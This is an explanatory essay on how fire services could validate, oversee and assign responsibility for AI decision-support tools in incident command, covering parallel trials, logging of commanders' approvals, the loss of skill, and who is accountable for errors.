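Individual services can write their own rules. Humberside Fire and Rescue Service says in its *Freedom of Information* reply that it has a formal AI policy and a steering group, and that AI makes no decisions alone. Its chatbots help staff find internal documents, and staff have time to read the originals. That assurance about decisions would mean much less for a withdrawal warning that leaves 60 seconds to check.

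American guidance for the fire service is also advisory. In *AI risk management*, Smith and Falkestein-Smith suggest how departments could apply the voluntary framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology. A department would sort tools by how autonomously they act, assess what happens when they fail, and give life-safety tasks the strictest scrutiny. This would sensibly give a withdrawal warning stricter scrutiny than a report-writing tool, but it leaves each department to decide how much testing is enough. Johnson and Marshall recommend their own company's safety outline for AI products, UL 3115, as a reference point, though they acknowledge that it was not written specifically for fire services.

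The Australian handbook by Drummond and colleagues covers emergency decision making in general, but its advice also applies to AI. It recommends using tools designed for the task, training the people who use them, and setting times or events that trigger a review. This advice does not give an Australian commander a legal right to 60 seconds for a check.

### Running a system in parallel

Before relying on a system, a service can run it alongside its commanders without letting it influence their decisions. TracPlus calls this parallel validation. The service records the system's recommendation and the commander's decision, then compares both with what happened. It repeats the comparison over time, because a system that works well in one season may do worse in the next.

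The commander must not see the software's output during the trial, or the two records will not be independent. Someone else could watch the output, with a rule for when to interrupt. That rule should require them to interrupt if the software predicts a collapse where a crew is heading, even if doing so compromises the data.

A short trial without serious errors is only weak evidence that software is reliable. If the software makes no serious error in n independent incidents, the "rule of three" puts the upper 95% confidence limit on its true rate of serious errors at roughly 3/n. Thirty incidents without a serious error are therefore compatible with an error rate of about 10%, and lowering the limit to 1% would take about 300. Those incidents would also have to resemble the ones where the service plans to use the software, since results from hundreds of house fires are little evidence of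 how it would perform at a battery store.

Some of the software's outputs are easier to check against outcomes than others. If it predicts a breakthrough within ten minutes, the service can find out whether the prediction was right, unless crews prevented the breakthrough. If it recommends attacking from the rear and the commander attacks from the front, nobody will see how the rear attack would have gone. Experienced officers would have to judge that from the records, preferably without knowing which plan came from the software.

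Parallel running became part of a wider debate in aerial firefighting this year. Todd O'Hara, chief executive of TracPlus, argues that agencies have adopted AI gradually without deciding who is responsible for its errors. He wants AI to supplement experts, so that it can be judged against their own decisions. Head (2026), in *AI tools for aerial firefighting prompt optimism — and caution*, contrasts his view with that of Thomas Grübler, a co-founder of OroraTech, which sells satellite fire detection and spread forecasts. Grübler wants to give non-experts the tools that experts use, because many agencies that now face wildfires have no trained fire analyst.

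Grübler is right that the proper comparison for such an agency is its current practice, which may be no forecast at all. But its staff will be less able to notice a bad forecast, so their approval adds less protection. A remote analyst could provide the missing expertise if there is time to call one, as there often is with a spread forecast covering the next 24 hours. For a warning that leaves 60 seconds to act, the agency would need a rule that experts had tested beforehand.

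Both companies have something to sell. TracPlus, whose business is record-keeping, argues that agencies need complete operational records before they can evaluate AI. It cites two years of analysis of half a million records as evidence that inputs are unreliable, but gives no error rates. OroraTech benefits if agencies without experts buy forecasts. The two companies are also partners, and announced a data-sharing arrangement in October 2025. Grübler concedes that it can be hard to prove that detection works, because firefighters may never visit a remote fire to confirm it. He also told Head that OroraTech has held back a prototype AI agent because it can't yet be trusted.

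### Preparing for a wrong recommendation

An independent size-up, the commander's own first assessment of the scene, is the easiest preparation. The commander looks at the building and states what the fire is doing before opening the tablet. Doing this on arrival takes no time from the later 60 seconds and gives the commander something to compare with the warning. Wolbers recommended similar independence for a second commander, although his experiment did not test it. The commander also needs to update the size-up, because a ten-minute-old view of the fourth floor is a poor reason to reject a current warning.

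Drills can test whether a commander can track crews with the software switched off, and whether the commander notices when its map puts a crew in the wrong place. In FireRescue1's *When the machine thinks for us*, the Missouri fire chief Brian Schaeffer suggests manual practice and tabletop exercises that compare officers' instincts with AI advice. He also proposes following each AI-assisted decision with a short discussion of what the software missed. For a fair test, the discussion should also cover what the officer missed.

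Times measured in drills can replace the invented numbers in the time budget. A service could time 20 camera checks by commanders who are also answering the radio. If most take 70 seconds instead of 40, the check no longer fits the budget and the policy has to change. The service could also time withdrawals through smoke and plan for the slow ones, because if it planned for the average, many crews would still be inside when the time ran out.

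A service can then use logs to test whether approval works as a check. TracPlus advises recording what the system recommended, when, from which data and with what confidence, along with what the person decided. The service can compare approval rates for recommendations that turned out right and wrong, and look at response times. If commanders usually approve within three seconds and the quickest check takes 40 seconds, they are not making the check, although some may already have known the answer from their size-up. A full log also has to include the items the filter withheld.

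These logs should keep the original messages and readings. Varone (2026) warns in *AI and the Integrity of Reports from Fire Departments and EMS Providers* that AI-written reports raise doubts about whether they contain the responder's own recollection or an algorithm's reconstruction. An investigator who had only an AI summary of the apartment fire couldn't tell whether the commander knew about the hot window at the time.

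Commanders could be reluctant to refuse advice if they fear the log will be used against them. A service can reduce this fear by reviewing accepted and rejected advice in the same way, and by judging each decision on what the commander could have known at the time. Drummond and colleagues note that good decisions can have bad outcomes. A service should not penalise a commander solely because advice they reasonably refused later proves right.

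Someone also has to be responsible for the thresholds. That person should be able to state the current setting, its miss rate and the date of the last test, and should have the power to reject a vendor's update or withdraw the system. A named officer is better than a committee because crews know whom to tell when warnings are going wrong. The officer still needs the incident logs and some technical help to check the settings rather than just sign off on them.

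### Fire officers' worries about lost skill

Even well-designed checks depend on commanders who can still read a fire. Schaeffer thinks AI removes the mental effort through which officers develop judgement. He describes younger officers who run simulations quickly but freeze when an event doesn't fit the template. In *Are We Training Firefighters or AI Dependents?*, McComb (2025), a fire chief in Michigan, has a similar worry about firefighters who ask ChatGPT to write their reports or explain policies. His own department uses AI to draft memos and summarise documents.

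Neither chief measured loss of skill. Most of McComb's examples come from office work, and someone who writes poor reports may still read smoke well. Schaeffer cites research that found less brain activity in people who relied heavily on AI for complex tasks, but this doesn't show that they would be worse at commanding a fire. The fall in doctors' unaided detection of bowel growths is more relevant because it concerns a skill they used at work, though in a different job.

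Lost practice is a plausible mechanism, though. TracPlus summarises the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that the better automation works, the less people practise the job it does, so they are least prepared when it fails. It gives the example of Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disengaged over the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. TracPlus attributes the crew's failure to recover to long reliance on automation. But the crew were also flying at night with unreliable instruments, so we can't tell from the accident how much of the failure came from lost skill.

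Incident commanders may be more vulnerable to skill loss than pilots in one respect, since many get little practice at large incidents to begin with. But simulations could give them more practice than real fires do. A service could check whether a system weakens commanders' skills by testing the same commanders without the software before introducing it and again each year. It would also need a comparison group that doesn't use the system, because fewer fires or a change in training could also lower the scores.

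### Responsibility for errors

Schaeffer says the human in charge is responsible when AI advice leads to harm, and that every policy should make that explicit. Under this rule, crews know who gives the orders, and a commander can't blame the AI for a bad decision. But if the commander had no independent information or no time to check the advice, the rule assigns blame without giving the commander any control.

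TracPlus spreads responsibility along a chain from the developer through the agency to the commander. It compares this with the Boeing 737 MAX, whose automatic control system pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor readings, contributing to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing had left the system out of the pilots' flight manual, and a US congressional committee also blamed faulty technical assumptions and weak oversight by the regulator. Trained pilots did not make up for those earlier decisions.

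The two answers are compatible if the commander is responsible for using the available control and others are responsible for providing it. Suppose the crews at the apartment fire stay on the fourth floor and the fire catches them. A trained commander who had a working camera and enough time but ignored the warning should answer for that choice. If the service set a rule to disregard such warnings without testing how often they were right, its leaders should answer for the rule. If the display showed a frozen temperature reading as current, the vendor should answer for concealing the fault, and perhaps the service should too if it never asked what the display does when a sensor fails. Courts may divide legal liability differently, depending on the country's law and the contract.
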